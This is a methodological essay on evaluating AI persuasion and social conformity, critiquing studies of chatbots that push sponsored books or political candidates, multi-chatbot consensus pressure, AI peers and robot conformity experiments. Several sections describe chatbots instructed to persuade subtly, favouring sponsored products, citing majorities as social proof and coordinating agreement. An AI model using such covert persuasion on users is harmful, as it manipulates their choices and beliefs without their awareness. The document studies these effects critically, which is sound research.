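| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% |

Choosing at random would have given about 20%. The persuasive chatbot beat the search engine by 38.8 percentage points, but this comparison changes both the interface and the instruction to persuade. Including a neutral chatbot separates the two effects. Replacing the search page with a neutral chat accounts for 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and telling the AI to persuade accounts for the other 34.4.

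The last two rows of the table need a little more caution because Salvi and colleagues ran those conditions in February 2026, two weeks after finishing the others. Comparing the subtle chatbot with the openly persuasive one means comparing people from two separate rounds of recruitment. The gap of 20.5 points is too large for this to matter much, but a difference as small as the 5.7 points between the labelled and unlabelled versions would be harder to interpret.

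The study also measured a choice with consequences, whereas most persuasion studies ask for an opinion. Participants expected to receive the book they picked, although logistical problems later forced the researchers to pay out its price instead. Each person could also swap the book for a dollar. In each condition, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, and the differences between conditions were not significant. Salvi and colleagues infer that the AI had produced genuine conviction.

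That inference goes somewhat beyond the data. With about 400 people in each condition and roughly a third keeping their book, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 9 or 10 percentage points, and a lower chance after correcting for multiple tests. It could therefore have missed a noticeably weaker attachment to the books among persuaded customers. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion conditions and by 1.2 points in the search engine condition.

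### Two AIs with opposite aims

In an election study, the natural comparison may be an AI that supports the other candidate. For *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that favoured one of the two leading candidates. Everyone discussed the election with a chatbot, so neither talking to a chatbot nor discussing the election can explain a difference between the groups.

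However, the gap between the two groups combines two effects, since one AI pulls people towards a candidate while the other pushes them away. Canadians who talked to the AI supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the AI supporting Pierre Poilievre. Within the pro-Carney group, support for him rose by 5.0 points over the conversation. In the United States, the gap in support for Kamala Harris was 3.1 points, and the rise within the pro-Harris group was 2.1 points. A campaign deciding whether to run such a chatbot would want to know how much it would gain over doing nothing. That gain is probably closer to the rise within each group, although the rise also includes any drift in people's answers that the AI didn't cause.

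*Nature* published the referees' reports on the paper, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. Several objections concern measurement. Voters rated their preference on a single scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Donald Trump. Two referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed out that a rating of 50 could mean liking both candidates, disliking both or not caring. They also asked whether the scale inflates the effects by forcing people to rate one candidate against the other. Another referee doubted that moving from 100 to 98 means much, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint.

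One referee also complained that more than 40 statistical models were run with no correction for the false positives that so many tests will produce. The published supplement reports adjusted values next to the unadjusted ones, and the main effects on vote choice remain significant after the adjustment.

The referees were also wary of the paper's claim that the effects it measured exceed those of typical video adverts. One thought the effects would look much like those of earlier messages by humans after correction for multiple tests. The adverts' effects also come from other experiments, with their own control groups and questions. The choice of control can change a single model's measured effect from 8.8 points to 2.9, so a difference of a few points between studies is hard to interpret unless their controls match.

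### Guessing what the study wants

A *demand effect* is a change in answers that occurs because participants guess what result the researchers want. It is a particular worry in persuasion research because the treatment reveals the study's purpose. Someone who has listened to an AI praise a policy for ten minutes, and then sees the same question about it again, can easily work out which answer would count as a success. A control participant who chatted with the AI about dogs has no such clue, so using an off-topic chat as the control doesn't remove demand effects. None of the other controls in the table removes them completely.

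A control group that talks to an opposing AI may increase the bias from demand effects, even though both groups can guess the study's purpose. Participants who want to oblige shift towards Harris in one group and towards Trump in the other, so the two demand effects add up. According to Nature Asia (2025), people in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

Many people in the UK studies probably also had a good idea of what was being tested. The 76,977 participants included repeat participants, and only 42,357 different people took part. If nobody took the same study twice, about 73% of those in the second and third studies had already been in an earlier one. At the end of each study, the researchers told participants that they were testing whether AI could change people's political views.

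There are still good reasons to doubt that demand effects explain most of the results. Participants in the UK studies didn't know which model they were talking to, yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them about 3 points more than its predecessor. Politeness should have increased both versions' effects equally, unless the newer one made its purpose more obvious. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some of the AIs to avoid facts and evidence. The pro-Poilievre AI raised his support by 2.5 points over the conversation when it had this instruction, and by 7.2 points when it didn't. Participants had as much reason to be polite in both cases. But the pro-Carney AI's effect didn't clearly drop, so this evidence is mixed.

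Politeness is also unlikely to explain effects that last a month, although some people may remember their last answer and repeat it. And politeness hardly applies to the book study, because people can't adjust their answers to suit a purpose they haven't noticed, and only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

Researchers can also test for demand effects by telling a random half of participants what result they expect. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) did this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, using five existing experiments and more than 12,000 people, and found that sharing the expected result did not change the findings. Even paying people to give the expected answer had no consistent effect. This is reassuring about online surveys, but a chatbot that replies to everything a person types may put more social pressure on them than a questionnaire,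 so the test is worth repeating with one.

### People who leave before the end

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can stop being comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. For example, if people who hate being lectured quit a persuasive chat halfway through, those who remain will be easier to persuade, on average, than the control group, and the AI will seem more persuasive than it is.

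Unequal dropout undermines the comparison between groups. One of Lin and colleagues' referees raised a different concern, that people who volunteer to chat with an AI may be unusually open to it. Such volunteers end up in both groups, so the comparison is still fair, but the result may not apply to people who would never have signed up.

An off-topic chat helps here because it is about as demanding as the persuasive one. In the first UK study, 3.1% of the control group left without giving a final answer, the same share as among people who talked to GPT-4o. Other conditions were less well matched. The share was 10.6% for Qwen1.5-0.5B, a tiny model that participants may have found tiresome to talk to. In the second study, it was 4.9% for GPT-4.5 and 1.5% for the control group.

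Dropout matters more when the effect being measured is small. Suppose 5% of people leave a persuasive chat and the rest move 10 points towards the AI's position. The true average is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points if the leavers would not have moved at all, and 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0 points if they would have moved 10 points away from the AI's position. Dropout on this scale can't account for a 10-point effect, but it could easily create or hide a half-point difference between two models.

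The UK studies repeated their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion. The advantage of talking to GPT-4o over reading its message rose from 2.94 to 3.09 points, and the same advantage for GPT-4.5 fell from 3.60 to 3.44, so the conclusions held. The assumption is sensible but not the most pessimistic, since it doesn't allow for people who left because the AI had annoyed them into disagreeing more strongly.

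### Majorities inside the messages

Experiments in which a person talks with a single AI avoid the main problem in Song and colleagues' study, where participants saw several chatbots agree with one another. But these experiments may still measure more than the effect of the AI's arguments.

But a single AI can tell people what others think. Salvi and colleagues found that their persuasive chatbots used social proof 33 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than other books. In most conversations in the UK studies, the researchers randomly assigned the AI one of eight persuasion strategies. One strategy was to show that others agreed, with "concrete statistics about local support" where possible. Another included public opinion among the appeals the AI could use. The overall persuasive effects are averages over all of these conversations.

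None of the control conditions removes the influence of claims about how many people support a policy. An off-topic chat about dogs contains no such claims, so their whole influence remains in the measured effect. A persuasive text by the same model may contain some of them, and the comparison would then subtract an unknown part of their influence. An opposing AI can cite a majority for the other side, which widens the gap between the groups further.

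The size of the error depends on how often the AI makes these claims. If a share q of its conversations include one, and it makes them regardless of whom it is talking to, a comparison with an off-topic chat estimates:

argument effect + q × social increment

In the tram example, the argument effect was 8 points and the social increment was 7. An AI that mentioned a majority in 40% of its conversations would have a measured effect of 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 10.8 points. Even with a better control group, the evaluator could not tell that 2.8 of those points came from social proof, because the claims about a majority are part of the treatment. To measure their contribution, the evaluator has to randomly vary what the AI is allowed to write.

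## Varying the number of AI speakers with the arguments held fixed

Researchers can vary the number of chatbots supporting a position without changing the arguments they make. Suppose one group of participants reads five arguments for the tram line from a single chatbot, and another group reads the same five in the same order from three chatbots taking turns. If the second group ends up more favourable to the line, the content of the arguments can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both groups.

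This comparison estimates the social increment. It can't reveal the argument effect, since everyone hears the arguments.

Researchers could also have every chatbot make the same argument, as often happens in a comment thread, instead of dividing the arguments among them. People who face three chatbots would then read the argument three times, so a fair comparison needs a single chatbot that also makes it three times. Psychologists dealt with several of these complications in studies of human speakers long before anyone tried the design with AI.

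### Experiments with human speakers

In *Effects of Source Magnification of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes* (1981), Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty showed students either one or three speakers, who gave either one or three arguments for a proposal such as a compulsory final-year exam. Students agreed most when three speakers gave three different arguments, and agreed less when a single speaker gave the same three.

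Harkins and Petty attribute this to attention. They suggest that each new speaker prompts listeners to think afresh about the message, which makes good arguments more persuasive. When the arguments were weak, extra speakers made the message less persuasive, presumably because listeners noticed the flaws.

This complicates the measurement of social proof, because a gap between one speaker and three may come partly from closer attention to the arguments. If people simply took agreement as a reason to agree, extra speakers should make weak arguments more persuasive as well as strong ones. Running the experiment with both kinds of argument would therefore help to tell these explanations apart, but none of the AI studies described below did so.

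The effect also depends on whether people believe the speakers are independent. In *Information Utility and the Multiple Source Effect* (1987), Harkins and Petty found that several independent speakers were more persuasive than a single speaker, but this advantage disappeared when the speakers were presented as a committee that had worked together. Several chatbots running on one model are much more like the committee than like independent speakers.

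*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues, 2007) compared three group members who each voiced an opinion once with one member who voiced it three times. People thought the opinion was more widespread when three members had voiced it. But one member repeating it also made it seem more widespread than a single statement did, even when people knew that the same person was speaking each time. The main outcome was people's estimate of what the group thought, rather than a change in their own opinions.

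Roggeveen and Johar tested two explanations for why people believe repeated statements more than new ones. The statements may feel familiar, or people may attribute the repetitions to different sources and conclude that several sources endorse them. If the second explanation is right, a single chatbot that repeats itself already provides some social proof, so comparing it with three chatbots would understate how much social proof adds.

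In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) asked whether people notice when many reports rest on one source. Participants read articles about the prospects of Japan's economy, most of them optimistic. For some participants, the optimistic articles cited different primary sources, and for others they all cited the same one. Both groups were about equally confident in the conclusion, even when participants had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

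People may discount agreement when they are told outright that the speakers worked together, but not when they have to infer it from a citation. Few users of a group chat with three named chatbots will ask whether one model is writing all the messages. An evaluator should therefore decide what to tell participants about who writes the messages, and report it, because what they are told could change the size of the social increment.

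### One, three or five chatbots

Song and colleagues used the fixed-script design with AI. They wrote five arguments for each side of two topics, self-driving cars and violent video games. A lone chatbot gave all five arguments for its side. In the larger groups, the chatbots took turns giving the same arguments in the same order. GPT-4 wrote only short replies to participants, such as a sentence acknowledging their view or a question about it. Every participant discussed both topics, and the chatbots agreed with them on one and disagreed on the other.

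Participants rated their opinions on a scale from 1 to 6 before and after the conversations. When the chatbots disagreed with them, people who faced three chatbots moved an average of 0.51 points towards the chatbots' position, while people who faced one moved an average of 0.16 points away. The gap of 0.67 points is statistically significant. Since the arguments were the same, it is an estimate of the social increment.

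A change of −0.16 points in a group of 31 could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that the script persuaded anyone who disagreed with it when a single chatbot delivered it. The arguments were short and generic (for example, that self-driving cars might not be perfected yet), and the chatbot could not adapt them to what people said. The result may not hold for a stronger persuader, which would leave less room for other speakers to add to its effect.

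The estimate is also imprecise. The paper gives the number of participants as 93 in one place and 94 in another, or just over 30 in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.67-point gap, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.2 to 1.1 points, so the true gap could be modest or very large.

The result also does not pass a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. The researchers compared the groups' opinion changes in four overlapping parts of the data: each of the two topics, the conversations in which the chatbots agreed with the participant, and those in which they disagreed. The overall tests gave p-values of about 0.02 for video games and 0.03 for disagreement. The correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so it requires a p-value below 0.0125. It is strict for tests that share data, but it still gives a reason to treat the finding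 as promising rather than settled.

On self-driving cars, the number of chatbots made no visible difference (p = 0.92). This result averages in people the chatbots agreed with, so it could hide an effect among those they disagreed with. Checking would mean splitting each group again, leaving about 16 people in each part. We therefore can't tell from this study whether the effect appears only on some subjects or the result for self-driving cars is a fluke.

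### Why five chatbots did no better than three

People who faced five chatbots did not change their opinions significantly more than people who faced one. Song and colleagues suggest this is due to *psychological reactance*, a tendency to resist persuasion that feels like a threat to one's freedom. On their account, three chatbots create enough pressure to persuade people, but five create so much that people resist.

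That is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. The three-chatbot group differed significantly from the one-chatbot group and the five-chatbot group did not, but this doesn't establish that three and five differ from each other. Song and colleagues report no significant difference between three and five when the chatbots disagreed with participants. They also did not measure reactance directly. A simpler possibility is that the effect levels off, as it did in Asch's experiments once there were three opponents.

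The five-chatbot group was also younger, with an average age of 32 compared with 38 or 39 in the other groups. The published checks for differences between the groups cover things like driving experience, attitudes to AI and a general tendency to conform, but not age. The researchers also found that younger people were more susceptible. In the three-chatbot group, people moved about 0.03 points less towards chatbots that disagreed with them for each additional year of age, though this trend fell just short of significance. A younger group should therefore have moved more, if anything, so its age is unlikely to explain why five chatbots were no more persuasive than three.

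Age is a bigger problem for the study's finding about pressure. On self-driving cars, people who faced five chatbots rated the pressure to agree 0.70 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who faced one. Within the five-chatbot group, ratings were 0.035 points lower for each additional year of age. That group was on average 6.6 years younger than the single-chatbot group, so age could account for about 0.23 points, or a third of the gap.

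People's own accounts don't match their ratings either, because they suggest that five chatbots were the most persuasive. Among people whom the chatbots disagreed with, 18% of those with one chatbot wrote that it had influenced their opinion to some extent, compared with 29% with three and 37% with five.

### What else changed with the number of chatbots

Even with the arguments held fixed, the conversations differed in more than the number of speakers. In the larger groups, the chatbots sometimes endorsed one another with lines such as "I couldn't agree with Cody more", and a host chatbot that ran the discussion also pointed out that the others agreed. These remarks appeared only in the conditions with several speakers, because a lone chatbot has nobody to endorse.

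The host's remarks are majority signals, so they belong in the social increment. But because of them, we can't tell how much of the 0.67 points came from the number of speakers and how much from the host announcing that the speakers agreed. A company that put three assistants in a chat without a host to point out their agreement might see a smaller effect.

To separate these influences, the researchers could have randomly assigned some participants in the three-chatbot group to chatbots that gave their arguments without mentioning one another, and the rest to chatbots that also repeatedly said the others were right.

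### An AI peer who gives in or holds out

Agreement can also come from another listener. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan talk to a chatbot that urged them to eat regular or balanced meals. A quarter of them talked to this persuader alone. The others were joined by a second chatbot, Yuu, which the persuader was also trying to convince. Yuu objected for two turns, then either agreed in the third or kept objecting to the end. Some participants first had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

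Sasaki and Inaba measured attitude change on a five-point scale. The table shows how each group of 120 compared with people who talked to the persuader alone, calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

| | After a friendly chat with Yuu | Without the chat |
|---|---|---|
| **Yuu gives in** | +0.27 (not significant) | −0.16 (not significant) |
| **Yuu holds out** | −0.36 (significant) | Not tested |

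The paper's title suggests that people follow an AI that gives in. The main evidence is the 0.63-point gap between the two groups that had the friendly chat, but more than half of that gap comes from the holdout making the persuader less effective. Adding a Yuu that gave in made no significant difference compared with the persuader working alone, and without the chat beforehand, its group moved slightly less. This comparison would matter most to an advertiser considering adding a pliable AI companion to a sales chatbot, and the experiment doesn't settle whether the companion would help.

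The table has an empty cell because everyone who met a stubborn Yuu had already spent five turns getting friendly with it. People alone with the persuader had no such chat, so the drop of 0.36 points could come from Yuu's objections, from the friendliness that made them more convincing, or partly from having talked about other habits first. A group that met a stubborn Yuu without the friendly chat would have helped to separate these explanations.

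A larger problem with attributing the 0.36 points to social influence is that the arguments were not fixed. GPT-4.1 wrote both chatbots' messages during the conversation. The researchers instructed Yuu to offer counterarguments, so when Yuu held out, participants read several turns of reasons against changing their diet as well as seeing an example of someone who hadn't changed theirs. When Yuu was present, the researchers also instructed the persuader to answer Yuu's objections as well as the participant's, in messages of no more than five sentences, which left less room for the participant's concerns.

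Sasaki and Inaba also asked participants to look back and rate how far they had accepted the persuasion at each turn. In the third turn, these ratings jumped when Yuu gave in and did not rise significantly when it held out. But in the first two turns, while Yuu was still objecting, acceptance had been lower than among people alone with the persuader, so some of the jump may have been a recovery from the effect of the objections.

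Before the experiment, participants also practised judging whether Yuu had accepted the persuasion in ten sample exchanges. This taught them to watch for the event the researchers were studying, and may have suggested to some of them how they were supposed to respond.

Finally, the question changed between the two measurements. Beforehand, participants said how often they ate three meals a day, or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they said how often they would like to eat three meals, or whether they would like to consider balance in future. Many people who skip breakfast would like to skip it less often, so scores would probably have risen even without persuasion. When a conversation covered both regular and balanced meals, the researchers used whichever answer had changed more, which would tend to raise the scores further.

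Comparisons between groups are still fair because every group answered the same reworded question. But we can learn little from the size of any one group's change, because it reflects both persuasion and the ordinary gap between what people do and what they wish they did.

### Panels of AI advisers

On questions with a correct answer, it can be sensible to give more weight to several advisers than to one. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions about real cases, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. In the part of the study on panel size, 260 participants made 50 predictions each. For each case, they answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again.

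The advisers were *decision trees*, simple models that make a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o turned each tree's reasoning into a short explanation. Equal accuracy is a good feature of this design because it ensured that people who saw a larger panel had no better individual adviser than people who saw only one.

The number of advisers did not significantly affect how often people who disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer. On income, the rates were 54% with one adviser, 64% with three and 60% with five. The corresponding rates were 33%, 40% and 40% for reoffending, and 43%, 45% and 40% for speed dating. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences.

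How much the advisers on a panel agreed seemed to matter far more. The table breaks down the same switching rates by how the advisers split.

| Task | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Speed dating | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A larger panel can be unanimous, but it also has more chances to disagree. If people switch more when the panel is united and less when it is divided, adding advisers may have little effect on average.

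Switching on income was higher when panels were unanimous (84%, against 44%), but this does not show that unanimity caused the increase. Tsuchiya and Baba assigned only the size of the panel and recorded which panels agreed. Advisers are more likely to agree on clear-cut cases, where their explanations will also tend to be more convincing. A participant who got such a case wrong at first may have switched because they saw an obvious point they had missed.

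Switching more often for a united panel is also reasonable, even for someone with no wish to please the AIs. By the earlier calculation for three independent judges, a 3–0 panel is right about 93% of the time, compared with only 70% for the majority of a 2–1 panel, because two opposing votes cancel out.

In all three tasks, people switched less often for a 4–1 panel than for a 3–0 panel, although the two should be equally trustworthy because the dissenter cancels out one vote and leaves a lead of three. A single dissenter may weaken a panel's influence more than the evidence warrants, as allies did in Asch's experiments. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two panels advised different people, the mix of cases may have differed, and advisers trained on the same data are not fully independent.

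A better test would use the researchers' data to compare participants who saw the same case, which would remove differences in how difficult the cases were. They drew each participant's advisers at random from a pool of 30 to 36 trees, so the same case would have produced a united panel for some people and a divided one for others.

Even that comparison would not hold the arguments fixed. Every adviser explained its prediction, so a 3–0 panel gave three explanations for one answer, while a 2–1 panel gave two for it and one against. Larger panels also gave more explanations as well as more votes. To isolate the effect of the votes, researchers would have to show everyone the same explanations and vary only how many advisers endorsed the answer.

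### Majorities, minorities and changing sides

The experiment in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* assigned the pattern of agreement among the AI agents. Each participant discussed one factual claim and one question of values with three agents, over four rounds of chat. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one opposed the participant and two took their side. The diffusion condition began like the minority condition, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

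On factual claims, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant. The change was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than in the diffusion condition, depending on the round. Differences on questions of values were smaller and less consistent. The change in confidence from start to end was 0.77 standard deviations more positive among people who saw opposition build gradually as supporters defected than among people who faced a lone dissenter.

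These large figures are for *absolute* change, which counts moves away from the agents' position the same as moves towards it. Some participants moved away, becoming surer of their original view, and wrote that repetitive or scripted-sounding agents felt like coordinated pressure. In the study's statistical model, the majority and diffusion conditions differed significantly in absolute change (p = 0.012), but their difference in directional change fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

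The paper concludes that the structure of agreement acts as a cue "independent of content", but the design doesn't establish this, because an agent that changes sides also changes what it argues. People in the majority condition heard three agents argue against them, while people in the minority condition heard one argue against them and two in their favour. The balance of arguments may explain the results just as well as the balance of votes. The experiment also had no single-agent condition, so it can't show how much two more opponents add to the effect of one.

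The participants' comments suggest a reason why counting speakers is not enough. In the minority condition, some people dismissed the two agents on their side as "yes-men" and gave more weight to the single dissenter, whom they saw as more independent.

### What to hold fixed

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by having the same chatbot deliver the whole script in every condition, while any other chatbots only state which side they are on. Every participant then hears the same arguments from the same speaker. Dividing the script among the speakers loses this consistency, because a chatbot that gives five arguments may seem better informed or pushier than one that gives a single argument. A divided script is still the right choice if the evaluator's product would divide its arguments that way.

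Whichever arrangement they choose, researchers need to keep the following the same across groups.

| Hold fixed | How to do it |
|---|---|
| Arguments | Write them in advance and use the same wording and order in every condition, including any arguments for the other side. |
| Repetition | Make each point once in total, or have the lone speaker repeat it as often as the group does. |
| Length and pace | Match the number of words and turns, and the delay between messages. |
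| Replies to the participant | Allow the same number of replies in each condition, and restrict them to brief acknowledgements. |
| Small talk | Give every group the same amount, including people who meet only one chatbot. |
| Remarks about agreement | Leave them out, or randomise them separately from the number of speakers. |
| Beliefs about independence | Tell every group the same thing about whether one model writes all the messages, and check that people understood it. |
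| Difficulty of the questions | Use the same questions in every condition, and randomly assign whether the speakers agree on each one. |
| Participants | Randomise within bands of age and initial opinion, so that small groups don't differ much by chance. |
| Outcome | Ask the same question before and after, and decide in advance which answers count. |

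## Distinguishing changed belief from compliance, and peer pressure from trust in machines

Suppose an experiment shows that three chatbots raise support for the tram line more than one does, using the same arguments. Some of the people who reported more support may now think the line is a good idea, while others may have said so only because three speakers seemed to expect it. Those who did change their minds may have followed the majority, or they may have trusted the chatbots because they consider machines experts. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the average rating alone, so they need further comparisons.

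### Answers the group will never see

The simplest way to find out whether people believe what they say in front of a group is to let them answer privately. Deutsch and Gerard did this with Asch's line-judging task. Some students sat together and answered aloud. Others sat in cubicles, answered by pressing buttons, and watched lights that supposedly showed the other students' choices. Both groups learned the majority's answer, but disagreeing was less awkward in a cubicle. The anonymous students followed the majority less often than those who answered aloud, though they still followed it a good deal.

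The drop is a rough estimate of normative influence, and probably too low, because students in cubicles still have some wish to fit in. Deutsch and Gerard offered some of the anonymous students a prize if their group was among the most accurate. These students made more than twice as many errors in the majority's direction as anonymous students who weren't offered one. They had no better reason to think the majority was right, so they were probably trying not to let the group down.

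In another variation, the majority influenced students far less when they had written down their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, even though nobody would read it. Asking people for their opinions before they talk to several chatbots could likewise weaken a majority's influence.

Political opinions can also shift when people answer in private. In a 1950s experiment by Richard Crutchfield, participants answered anonymously. Of those who faced a group in favour, 58% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of those who judged alone. Franzen and Mader compare this experiment with their own in Bern, where everyone answered aloud. In Bern, the gap in agreement between groups whose actors said yes and groups whose actors said no ranged from 23 percentage points, on giving the Swiss government more power, to 48, on giving citizens more liberties.

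Crutchfield's gap of 39 points is about the same as the Bern average of 38, although it comes from pressure in only one direction, while the Bern figure combines a push towards yes with a push towards no. The comparison is rough because the questions were different and Crutchfield's two groups had only 50 and 40 people. Still, it suggests that embarrassment at speaking up does not fully explain political conformity.

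In a chatbot study, participants usually rate their opinions on a survey page after the chat. The chatbots never see the ratings, but participants may not realise this. An evaluator could tell a random half of them that the chatbots will see and discuss their final rating, and the other half that nobody in the conversation will see it. The difference between the halves would estimate how much people adjust their ratings because they expect the chatbots to see them. It would not detect people who adjust their ratings for the researchers, who see them either way.

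### Paying for accuracy

Another remedy is to pay participants for correct answers, so that they lose money by going along with a wrong one. This reduced conformity somewhat in Bern, but the earlier studies that Franzen and Mader review have conflicting results on whether payment reduces it at all.

Baron and colleagues had people identify figures they had seen briefly, alongside two actors who gave wrong answers. They offered some participants $20 for being among the most accurate. This roughly halved conformity on easy questions, to 15%, but increased it on hard ones. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and they chose it more often when a correct response earned more money. Fujita and Mori found that paying individuals eliminated conformity, but that finding came from a group of only ten people.

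Franzen and Mader think their result casts doubt on the studies in which payment increased conformity. Both results could be right if payment makes people care more about accuracy, since copying the group improves accuracy on some questions and not others. Someone who can see that a line is too short should ignore the group, but someone who has no idea of the answer to a trivia question should probably copy the most popular answer, especially when money is at stake. On this view, payment weakens normative influence and strengthens informational influence, so a fall in conformity suggests that people had been giving answers they didn't believe, while a rise suggests that they were treating the group's answers as evidence.

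Paying people for correct answers is of limited use when measuring opinions, because opinions have no correct answer. Franzen and Mader therefore didn't pay for answers to their political questions. An evaluator could still pay for accuracy on factual beliefs that support an opinion, such as how often self-driving cars crash. If three chatbots shift people's unpaid estimates of the crash rate but not their paid ones, many participants probably never believed the new figure.

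### Asking again later, and watching what people do

Researchers can also ask participants again weeks later, when any awkwardness has passed. In the UK studies, more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, found that most changes in attitude after talking with an AI lasted a week, but after seven weeks only arguments in the form of stories still had an effect. People who remembered the conversation vividly tended to have shifted more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference.

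A lasting change in opinion is good evidence of belief, but it doesn't show that the arguments produced it. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* cites an experiment by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they met a unanimously opposed group, even though there was no discussion. A change that fades may still have been sincere, since people also forget arguments that once convinced them. To learn how long the social increment lasts, researchers would have to contact the one-chatbot and three-chatbot groups again and compare them with each other.

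Real choices test whether people will act on what they say. In the charity experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. A donation is harder to dismiss as politeness than a slider rating, because it costs the donor money. But people also give to charity because someone has asked them and refusing feels rude, so donors may have complied with the request without changing their opinion of the charity. The book study described earlier was better in this respect, because customers could later swap their choice for a dollar, which gave anyone who had only been going along an easy way out.

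### Groups of robots

Experiments with robots have tested whether machines can exert peer pressure. Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues (2014) repeated Asch's experiment with a group of small humanoid robots in place of the actors. Adults conformed to a human group but not to the robots. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) found the same for adults, but children aged seven to nine conformed to the robots. The children answered 87% of the questions correctly when alone and 75% with the robots present, and about three quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

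The adults' resistance could mean that people don't mind disagreeing with a robot, or that they don't trust a robot's eyesight, because on a line task anyone can see that the robots are wrong. Nicole Salomons and colleagues (2018) therefore used a game without an objectively right answer. Participants chose the picture that best fitted a word, then made a final choice. Half of the 30 participants saw three robots' picks before finalising their answer.

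Participants who saw the robots' picks switched to them 29% of the time. Those who did not see them switched to the same answer 6% of the time by coincidence, so the robots' influence was about 23 percentage points. Many participants stopped following the robots after the game counted one of the robots' answers as wrong. That pattern suggests trust more than peer pressure, since a mistake makes the robots less useful as guides but leaves the participant just as outnumbered.

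Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*. They conclude that machines reliably exert informational influence but exert normative influence only under some conditions, such as when they look human or appear to make eye contact. Song and colleagues' chatbots, which had names and cartoon faces, were more humanlike than a plain text box but less so than a humanoid robot.

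### Six people against one AI voice

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared human and machine influence on moral judgments. The 165 participants faced 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without any influence. In the human condition, six actors joined a live video call with their cameras on and all gave the same answer, which went against common moral views in 12 of the dilemmas. The participant spoke third from last. In the two AI conditions, participants heard recordings in a robotic voice that they believed came from an AI system. The supposed AI gave only its answer in one condition and added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning in the other. After speaking, every participant also recorded their answer on a private form.

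The AI that gave reasons and the six people each influenced participants significantly more than the AI that gave no reasons. The six people did not influence participants significantly more than the AI that gave reasons (p = 0.60). Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons is as influential as a human majority.

In the human condition, 56% of the spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote on the private form, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. Most people in the video call seem to have said things they didn't believe. One participant who had heard the AI without reasons explained the contrast: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

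Venerina and colleagues infer from matching spoken and written answers that people who heard the AI's reasons had truly changed their minds. They may be right, but the match is weak evidence. People who ignored the AI would also have given matching answers, which is probably what happened when the AI gave no reasons. Those who did follow the AI filled in the form moments after speaking, with the reasoning still fresh, so the form doesn't show whether their new view lasted.

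The claim that the two influences are equally strong is also shaky. With about 40 people in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the human group and the AI with reasons runs from about −0.2 to 0.4 on the study's index of conformity. The human group could therefore have had more influence than the AI, by a margin larger than the 0.31 difference made by adding reasons to the AI's answers. The index is puzzling because the paper describes it as the distance from answers predicted by the control group, yet treats a smaller distance as more conformity. Normally, answering like an uninfluenced control group would be a sign of resistance. The interviews fit the paper's reading, though, because people who had heard the AI without reasons often dismissed it as badly trained.

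A larger problem is that the experiment had no AI majority. Six people showed their faces on a live call and gave no reasons, while the AI was a single recorded voice that sometimes gave reasons. Because number, visibility, format and reasoning all varied with the kind of speaker, we can't attribute any difference or similarity in the results to whether the speakers were human or AI.

A fairer test would vary the number of speakers and their kind independently. In this invented example, everyone hears the same arguments for the tram line, and the figures are average support afterwards:

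| | One speaker | Three speakers |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 58 | 65 |
| **AI systems** | 61 | 66 |

A single AI has a 3-point advantage over a single person, while the extra speakers in a group of three add 7 points when they are people and 5 when they are AI systems. The two groups of three therefore differ by only 1 point, so comparing them alone would suggest that people and AI systems work in almost the same way. Comparing three people with one AI gives a 4-point gap that mixes the effect of the extra speakers with the effect of using an AI.

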